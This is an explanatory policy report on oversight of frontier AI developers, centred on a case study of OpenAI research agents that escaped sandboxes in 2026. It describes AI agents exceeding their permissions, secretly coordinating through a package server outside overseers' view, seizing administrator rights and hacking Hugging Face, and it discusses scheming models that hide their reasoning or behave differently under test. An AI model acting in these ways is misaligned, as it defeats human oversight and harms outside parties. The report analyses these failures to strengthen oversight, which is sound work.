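# Internal and external oversight for correcting an AI developer's course before risks become public

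## Who can correct an AI developer when only insiders see the danger?

Policy researchers call the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in the world. The people who oversee such a company examine what it does and, if they have the power, make it change course, but they do not manage it day to day. Some are directors of the company, and others are outsiders it has agreed to let in.

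Correcting an AI developer is hardest before the public knows there is a problem. A warning sign is evidence of serious danger, in a model or in a company's practices, that is known inside the company but not to the public. It might be a test result showing that a model can break into well-defended servers, or an engineer's email complaining that nobody is watching a risky experiment. Once a danger becomes public, regulators, customers, journalists and courts can all press the company to act. Until then, only the people who already know about it, and anyone they choose to tell, can do anything.

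### Why the first signs appear inside

A model goes through several stages before a customer sees it. The developer trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, often by rewarding successful attempts. Engineers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and staff test some of them. Employees then start using the model in their own work, for instance to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. After that, the developer may release the model to the public.

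The period of internal use can last weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, assumes that companies will always use their most advanced systems in-house first.

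The version employees use may also be riskier than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system change company code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Internal use generates none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that a released product does, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them.

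The best-established safeguard, testing a model shortly before release, comes near the end of the process. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying on it. METR, a research organization that itself tests models for developers, accepts that release tests are probably necessary, since they can prevent a good deal of harm by malicious customers. Crash tests work for cars because the main risk falls on the people who buy and use them, but a powerful model can do harm before it is released. An employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff are using it. Thieves could also steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the product, but it remains exposed to theft for as long as it holds the weights.

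Events in 2026 support METR's argument, at least for unintended behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of an unreleased model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and then restored limited access. Testing itself can also be dangerous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models were undergoing a safety test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

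A more speculative worry is that the finished model may no longer show warning signs that an earlier version showed. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Apollo, which tests models for such behavior, reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if two conditions hold: it misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught, and its developers cannot follow its reasoning. An intermediate checkpoint may fail one of these conditions even if the final version meets both. If developers respond to alarming reasoning during training by adding examples of better-sounding reasoning, and do so often enough, they may unintentionally remove the warning sign without removing the tendency to scheme.

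Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this argument and that no scheming model has yet appeared outside the laboratory. It also intends to perform, and perhaps sell, the assessments it recommends. Still, the argument fits with a better-known problem, which Apollo warned about in May 2026: some models can tell a test from real use and may behave more safely in the test. In either case, a clean result on the final model is weaker evidence than it looks, and records of how the company got there would be useful to an overseer.

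### The five steps of a correction

Suppose that a warning sign does appear. Before the company changes course, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the sign and sees that it may matter.
2. The warning passes from that person to others who can deal with it.
3. Someone competent judges how serious the danger is and what lies behind it.
4. Someone with the necessary power orders a change, such as pausing a training run, restricting access to a model or delaying a release.
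5. Someone checks that staff made the change and that it worked.

Research on industrial safety uses much the same sequence. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) describes a "learning cycle" of reporting, analysis, decision-making, implementation and follow-up, in which a failure at any step affects the end result. American nuclear regulation requires a similar process by law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for the storage of spent fuel, *§ 72.172 Corrective action*, requires licensees to identify and correct defects promptly. For a significant defect, they must also find the cause, prevent a repeat, document the matter and report it to the appropriate level of management.

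The parallel has limits. Nuclear operators can usually agree on whether a part is defective, but AI staff who see a model behave strangely in an experiment may disagree about whether they have found a danger, a quirk of the experiment or a bug. The judging step therefore matters more here than it does in most of the safety literature.

Because each step depends on the one before, losses accumulate. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) measures how much organizations learn from incidents by multiplying together the proportions of successive stages that they carry out properly. By the same arithmetic, if each of the five steps above succeeds 80 percent of the time, the company corrects about 33 percent of the dangers it could have corrected (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). A perfect outside reviewer, who ensured that the judging step never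 failed, would raise the figure only to 41 percent. These numbers are invented, and real failures tend to cluster, since a manager who discourages warnings is probably also slow to act on them. But they suggest why strengthening one step can help less than expected.

To find where the losses occur, Drupsteen and colleagues also analyzed answers from 303 safety professionals in seven Dutch sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. They found the greatest loss at the evaluation stage, when an organization should check whether it carried out the planned actions and whether they had any effect. The answers reflect the professionals' perceptions of their own workplaces, none of which was an AI company. Still, developers that release new models every few months are probably no better at this kind of checking.

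### Who can do what

A company's board of directors appoints and supervises the chief executive and can overrule management, so it is the overseer that can order a change. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This legal form gives directors a legal basis for putting safety ahead of revenue in a particular case, but it does not define how serious a danger must be to justify doing so.

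Boards are part of the company, but most directors are not present when a test goes wrong and rely on others to tell them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers name a person responsible for each risk, have the board oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and keep a separate audit function that can challenge those decisions without fear of colleagues' disapproval. The audit function can be an internal unit that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board rather than to management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) links this idea to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately.

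An independent reviewer from outside the company can assess and report on a decision, an incident or a risk report. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose at a given time. The company and the reviewer agree on the terms beforehand, including what the reviewer may see and publish. A good reviewer contributes most by judging, and may pass a warning to people who would not otherwise have heard it, but has no authority to stop anything.

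External auditors check a company against a standard. Brundage and colleagues say a proper audit covers the whole organization, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions. They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor who returns regularly is well placed to check whether the company made the changes it promised.

People often use "evaluation", "review" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect what a company can claim afterwards. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A review is an outsider's judgment of a particular report, decision or incident. An audit systematically checks a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. For example, an evaluation might show that a model can write working malware, and a reviewer might then judge whether the company responded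 sensibly. An auditor would check whether the company ran all the tests it had promised, on the models its staff actually use, and followed its own rules when the results came in.

Those rules usually come from the developer's own safety framework, a published account of how it will test models for severe risks and what it will do at set levels of danger. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Campos and colleagues criticized the early frameworks for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance, the level of risk that the company will not exceed. Without one, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure but has no agreed basis for calling the outcome unacceptable.

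The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work and corporate governance but cannot replace them, because insiders know their systems deeply while outsiders bring independence and specialist skills. Developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it seems right, because an auditor's finding changes nothing until somebody with authority acts on it. The distinction between insiders and outsiders may also be shifting. In September 2026, Apollo Research called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, arguing that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

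### What gets in the way

Some obstacles are institutional and concern who holds power. In early 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, with unusually good access to their unreleased models. Participation was voluntary, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any of the four could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A reviewer in that position has reason to be selective about which disagreements it pursues with the companies.

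Kwon and Casper describe a circular informational obstacle, in which overseers need information that they could compel only through oversight. Under a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, for example, regulators could demand a developer's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and an AI system used only inside the company gives them no reason to look. Directors face a milder version of this problem, because they can ask for almost any document but must first know that it exists.

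Commercial pressure can also limit scrutiny. Apollo observes that evaluators need the final or near-final model for a release test, so every day they spend on it postpones the release. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that the company can keep to its schedule. In a September 2026 passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had told executives that new models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. Goode and colleagues draw on the accident researcher Jens Rasmussen, who held that working practices drift under financial and competitive pressure, gradually weakening a system's defenses. Because this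 can happen without any single reckless decision, a board may never see a proposal that it could vote down.

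## What did OpenAI know before the Hugging Face attack became public?

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. By then, OpenAI staff had seen some of the behavior that led to the attack, around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5. But OpenAI says nobody there connected its agents with the intrusion until July 20. It told the public about the connection the next day.

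Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. On August 26 the company published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI did not have to disclose this much. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only June 26 to July 13, so OpenAI is the main source for what its staff saw in May.

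### The early signs, May 12 to July 7

During May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, and many ran in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with no internet access. Agents in different sandboxes were not supposed to communicate. But they could all reach the same internal server, which supplied software packages, and on May 12 an agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board.

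Nobody appears to have noticed at the time. OpenAI reconstructed the sequence after the attack, and its technical report includes earlier traces. Agents first wrote a file to the server on April 20, and on May 8 one tried and failed to reach the internet through it. The evidence from May 12 existed for 70 days before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, but staff knew about it for only part of that time.

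Members of an internal team were the first people known to have noticed. Around May 26, 56 days before the disclosure, they saw an agent using the message board and found instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not identify the team in either document or say whom the team told.

On June 27, 24 days before the disclosure, a security tool flagged scanning activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. They worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had also obtained administrator rights on the server the day before, which was more serious, but responders seem to have missed this until they found evidence of it on July 5.

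Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity crashed the server. Responders investigated the crash the next day, discovered that agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline. They canceled the agents' credentials, closed the route to administrator rights, and put a rebuilt server into service. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

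### From the attack to the disclosure

Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and later on July 8 they set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private code. These dates fit Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, which says that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out.

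On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with another service. On July 20 Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the attack by investigating a separate incident, and without that alert it might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server.

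Responders moved quickly once they took the danger seriously. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and by 17:37 they had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs. The staff on call on June 27 could presumably have recommended the same step.

OpenAI disclosed less in its July 21 announcement than in its later reports. It credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally but did not mention what staff had seen in May, on June 27 or on July 5 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI researchers described the message board on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI published the June 27 advice in its technical report 60 days after staff gave it.

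### Where the chances were lost

Each early sign gave OpenAI an opportunity to prevent the attack. For each sign, the table shows how many days remained before the first break-in at Hugging Face on July 11 and before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, and which of the five steps of a correction failed.

| Date | What happened | Days before the break-in | Days before the disclosure | Step that failed |
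|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message | 60 | 70 | Noticing |
| About May 26 | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 46 | 56 | Passing on |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to an evaluation and advise that it can continue | 14 | 24 | Judging |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts evaluations after rebuilding the server | 4 | 14 | Judging and checking |

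The classification of the late May failure is tentative. The team's observation did not reach the people leading the response in July, but the team may also have misjudged what it saw and not tried to warn anyone.

The June 27 failure is clearer because a warning reached responders and they identified the evaluation behind it, yet the runs continued. They may have continued because ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking could have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and it would not fully excuse the decision, because the agents were supposed to attack the targets in the test, which did not include the company's package server.

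In July, OpenAI ordered a repair to the server but did not address why the agents had attacked it. The company later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Agents that kept working on a seemingly impossible task became more likely to look for a way around it. These conditions had not changed when the evaluations restarted. The American nuclear rule on corrective action would have called for a deeper inquiry. Nobody confirmed that the repair had worked, either. The rebuilt server blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents found another way through on July 8, and OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until July 19.

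The delay also allowed the problem to grow. The model that led the attack was in training while the message board and unauthorized internet access were available. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of this behavior. If OpenAI had acted on the late May observation, it might have produced a less dangerous model as well as a more secure server.

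Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticized OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, concludes that the details "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". The hack does seem to have been avoidable. Few people could have predicted in May that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack another company, but agents had reached the internet from environments meant to prevent this, which was reason enough for staff to stop the runs and find out how.

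### How OpenAI explains the delay

OpenAI's main explanation is that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response were not aware of the message board or its significance. This is plausible for what the team saw in May, which may never have reached the security staff. It is harder to reconcile with the events of June 27, when on-call responders identified the message board themselves, only eight days before the response. The shorter August post does not address this discrepancy, and its timeline of sixteen events omits June 27.

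The company also says it ran the evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the most that its models could do. This is a good reason to switch off filters that stop a model from hacking, but not to leave the model unmonitored. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on most internal coding and many training runs, but not on these evaluations. The technical report attributes the gap to an earlier focus on coding rather than research workloads. Executives knew of at least part of this weakness from the two employees whose warning the New York Times reported.

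OpenAI also had difficulty classifying the problem. It acknowledges that misbehavior by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it at first understood even the Hugging Face attack primarily as a security issue. The July 5 response was similar. Security staff closed a security hole, while other teams were responsible for the question of why the models were looking for holes.

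In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the post published the same day, it accepted slightly more blame by writing "should have".

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty that let the evaluation continue on June 27 would have been a reason to stop it, provided that someone classified the alert as severe enough. OpenAI adds that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be so, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, an advantage they will not have with the next unfamiliar behavior. An alert also might not have been enough to prevent the breach,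 because OpenAI received one in June, two weeks beforehand, and the evaluation continued.

### What is still unknown

The most important gap concerns the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI wrote in its July 21 announcement that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, and later that the committee was overseeing the review. It has not said when the committee first heard about the agents' behavior. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew about the earlier containment failures or had any role in the decisions before the attack. The committee shares responsibility for the restart if it knew in June, but it had no chance to intervene if it heard nothing until July 20.

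It is also unclear who approved the restart on July 7 and whether that person knew about the June 27 finding. After the attack, between July 13 and July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but Platformer notes that this was outside the scope of the independent investigation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, it is difficult to judge how clearly the company had told the agents what was off limits.

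Members of Congress have tried to fill some of these gaps. Representative Greg Casar led a letter to OpenAI on August 10 and received a reply on August 31. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked for full answers by September 15. He asked how often models had gained unauthorized internet access, how often models used internally had exceeded their permissions in the past year, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the attack. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied those reports. The second letter is inexact in describing evaluations as continuing after both the June 27 and the July 5 alerts. OpenAI's report indicates that they were interrupted in July and then resumed.

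The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safety commitments with OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure in 2025, and the company must meet with them regularly. Not For Private Gain has urged them to examine how OpenAI kept the SSC informed. The content of the meetings is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the attorneys general have pursued the matter.

### Was the delay exceptional?

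OpenAI took longer to disclose at least one other incident. Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The interval alone does not show whether OpenAI detected the breach late or reported it late.

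By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of which happened in May or June, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. OpenAI often published incidents several months after they happened. It probably found some of these cases only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records, so the count depends on how thoroughly it searched as well as on how much went wrong.

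Anthropic published an account of three incidents of its own on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Reuters reported on August 5 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The coalition Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration mistakes involving an outside vendor, which left models with internet access they should not have had. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke through the barriers around them and coordinated on a large scale. The coalition also says that OpenAI's was the only one of these incidents that a company discovered early and then failed to fix properly.

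## How does a warning reach the board, and what stops it?

Most warnings at an AI developer start with someone who has little power to act on them. The team that saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in late May 2026 could report it, but only someone more senior could order a lasting halt to the tests. Such a warning usually goes from a researcher to a safety team, then to executives, and finally to directors. Each person along the way decides whether to pass it on and how to word it.

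### Losses on the way up

A researcher first has to decide that an odd result is worth reporting. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who test a model during training are often the people who build it. They have strong incentives to finish it quickly and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Even someone who is sure of the danger may stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues or fear of retaliation.

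A safety team then compares the result with the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence of severe risks and advises management. Management makes the decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule. This process suits dangers that the framework lists, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. The framework has no threshold for a danger that nobody anticipated, so the panel may never review it. Summaries also tend to leave out detail. An engineer might write that agents reached the internet and that nobody knows how, and a manager might in good faith report this as a network fault that staff are fixing.

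Executives have the most to lose from a delay. Safety frameworks generally commit a developer to pause if its safeguards are too weak for what its model can do. Schuett argues that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be extremely costly. The two OpenAI employees told executives that new models lacked proper monitoring, but nothing published so far shows that their warning went beyond those executives.

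Most directors work part-time, and the SSC has no staff of its own to make inquiries. Executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett mentions that members of OpenAI's 2023 board reportedly felt the chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld important information, but cautions that many details of that dispute are not public. Sending directors more reports does not always help, because a board that receives many overlapping ones can tire of them and still miss gaps in what they cover.

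### OpenAI's reorganization in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed the middle of the reporting line from its safety teams to the board. On July 10, the day before agents first broke into Hugging Face, Wired reported that the company was merging its safety and research teams under one leader and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

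The merger could help the company notice problems, because safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model tend to see them sooner. But the merger may also make warnings harder to pass on. If the heads of safety and research report separately to the chief executive, a serious disagreement between them will probably reach the top of the company. If both report to one vice president, that person can settle the matter before anyone more senior hears of it.

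A dispute followed over a second change. On August 17, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas of work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its public share offering.

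An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the description, telling The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

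The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether it is still a team. For someone with a warning, it matters more who covers all the subjects. Constantin concludes that no single team still does, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does. The Hugging Face attack involved network security, training rewards and cooperation between agents, and none of the three research leaders OpenAI described would obviously have been responsible for all of these.

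### Internal audit as a separate route

An internal audit unit gives directors information that does not pass through management. Its head, usually called the chief audit executive, typically reports to the board's audit committee, and the unit takes no part in building or selling the product. Such units are standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions.

Schuett explains the idea with the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists who support and challenge those teams, such as safety or compliance staff, and the third is internal audit. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a new model poses little danger, and the chief audit executive would then tell the board whether the method behind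 that judgment was sound.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, published in December 2025, divides the work into three levels. The table applies them to the Hugging Face case.

| Level | What auditors check | What they might have asked at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests and safeguards measure and limit what a model can really do | Do tasks that no model has ever solved push agents to look for a way around them? |
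| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Do the monitors that read models' reasoning cover evaluations as well as coding? |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Who must approve continuing a test after a security alert? |

Checks on a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Checks on systems and governance cost less, and their results last longer because logging and decision rules change more slowly than models. A company can pass a governance check and still be unsafe. Equifax, an American credit-reporting firm, had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched, and attackers exploited it.

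Schuett suggests several ways auditors could test an AI developer. They could examine how the company chooses which evaluations to run, and try to predict later results from early ones to see how far the evaluations generalize. They could sit in on discussions of results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only as a formality. They could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security.

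The Global Internal Audit Standards, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2024, set out what happens when auditors find a fault. The auditors compare what they saw with what should have happened, and give the cause and effect of the difference. Managers respond with a plan of action, and the auditors later confirm that the managers have carried it out. If managers accept a risk that the chief audit executive thinks exceeds what the company has agreed to bear, the executive must raise it with senior management and, if that does not resolve it, with the board. Auditors who examined the June 27 advice to let OpenAI's hacking evaluation continue might have found that responders had no rule for when to stop a test, and the board would have had a record of whether managers wrote one.

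Internal audit is too slow to serve as an alarm, however. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, while the December 2025 paper estimates that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid review, which auditors begin outside the annual plan when something unexpected happens, takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had started one on May 26, it would have finished between July 7, when the company restarted its evaluations, and July 21, when it disclosed its part in the attack. An audit earlier in the year would have had a better chance of helping, by finding that nobody was monitoring the evaluations. Continuous automated checks could be quicker, but they are expensive to build and somebody has to verify that the software works.

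The quality of an audit is also limited by the auditors' access. Organization charts and written procedures show how a company intends to work, but auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs to learn whether it works that way. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, which could expose an AI developer's model weights to theft. Possible compromises include isolated rooms and supervised, time-limited sessions. The same paper favors an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists, because the company can then keep its most sensitive material among its own employees.

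Both papers describe serious limits to internal audit. Auditors take up researchers' time, and Schuett expects they could delay a release by weeks or months. Researchers may resist an audit that could expose flaws in their own work. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and if a developer uses its own safety researchers, they may end up auditing controls they helped design. Managers also tend to find informal ways to influence a formally independent unit. This is probably the worst of these problems, because a compliant audit unit would leave directors more confident than they would be with no unit. Schuett proposes using external auditors as well.

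No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit unit that covers catastrophic risks from its models. Schuett found none, but allowed that companies might have arrangements they had not made public. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded and have internal audit units, but it is unclear whether these examine how the companies test frontier models. Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how its own safety methods could fail, and this team has reviewed one of the company's risk reports. Such criticism is useful, but a true audit unit would also check how managers make decisions and would answer to the board. Other developers may create audit units if they go public, since the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, though its rule does not specifically require auditors to examine the safety of AI models.

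Schuett also proposes that internal auditors take reports from staff whose concerns are ignored. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for objecting. Internal auditors could take the concern to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. At present, someone in that position has to rely on a hotline, a lawyer or the press.

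### What replaced OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms, which also barred them from mentioning that the agreement existed. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

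Within weeks, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces in full. The signatories also objected to confidentiality agreements, which they said let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They said ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

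OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Later that year, the company published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation. A hotline's value depends largely on whether its reports go to a board committee, bypassing management, or reach management through the company's lawyers. Senator Schatz's office released a letter asking OpenAI who its whistleblower channels report to. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about the company's whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government should step in.

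Anthropic made related promises in the October 2024 version of its safety framework. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive responsible for it, who had to tell the board about substantial ones. Complaints about that executive could go to a director.

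OpenAI's reforms restored former employees' right to criticize the company but did not permit current employees to share confidential information with outsiders, and this became the issue in 2026.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, and a week later the three published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council.

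OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did.

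The three researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says that communicating with METR was part of his job, and that managers told him orally, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he did it. Wang says that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and was discussing this work with directors and senior executives. He says he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

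The complaint against Wang had nothing to do with METR, so these stories do not fit neatly with the view that OpenAI fired three people for talking to METR. It is also hard to see how a single general statement from OpenAI could explain all three cases. In Korbak's case, the two sides disagree mainly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak followed them as they stood at the time. OpenAI has published neither the relevant policies nor the results of its inquiry, which could probably settle this.

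OpenAI did have reason to worry about confidentiality. On September 1, The Information had published an article, based on a leak, about a technique that reportedly made the company's Astra model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their own work. A developer also needs some control over what its staff send to outsiders, since details of how a model works could help a competitor or an attacker.

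Whichever side is right, employees now have more reason to hesitate before talking to an outside evaluator, because they cannot tell what the three did wrong. Wang warned former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why". Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Evidence that staff have become more afraid comes mainly from the researchers themselves, and more would be hard to collect because people who decide against raising a concern rarely say so. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier, so open disagreement had been fairly common.

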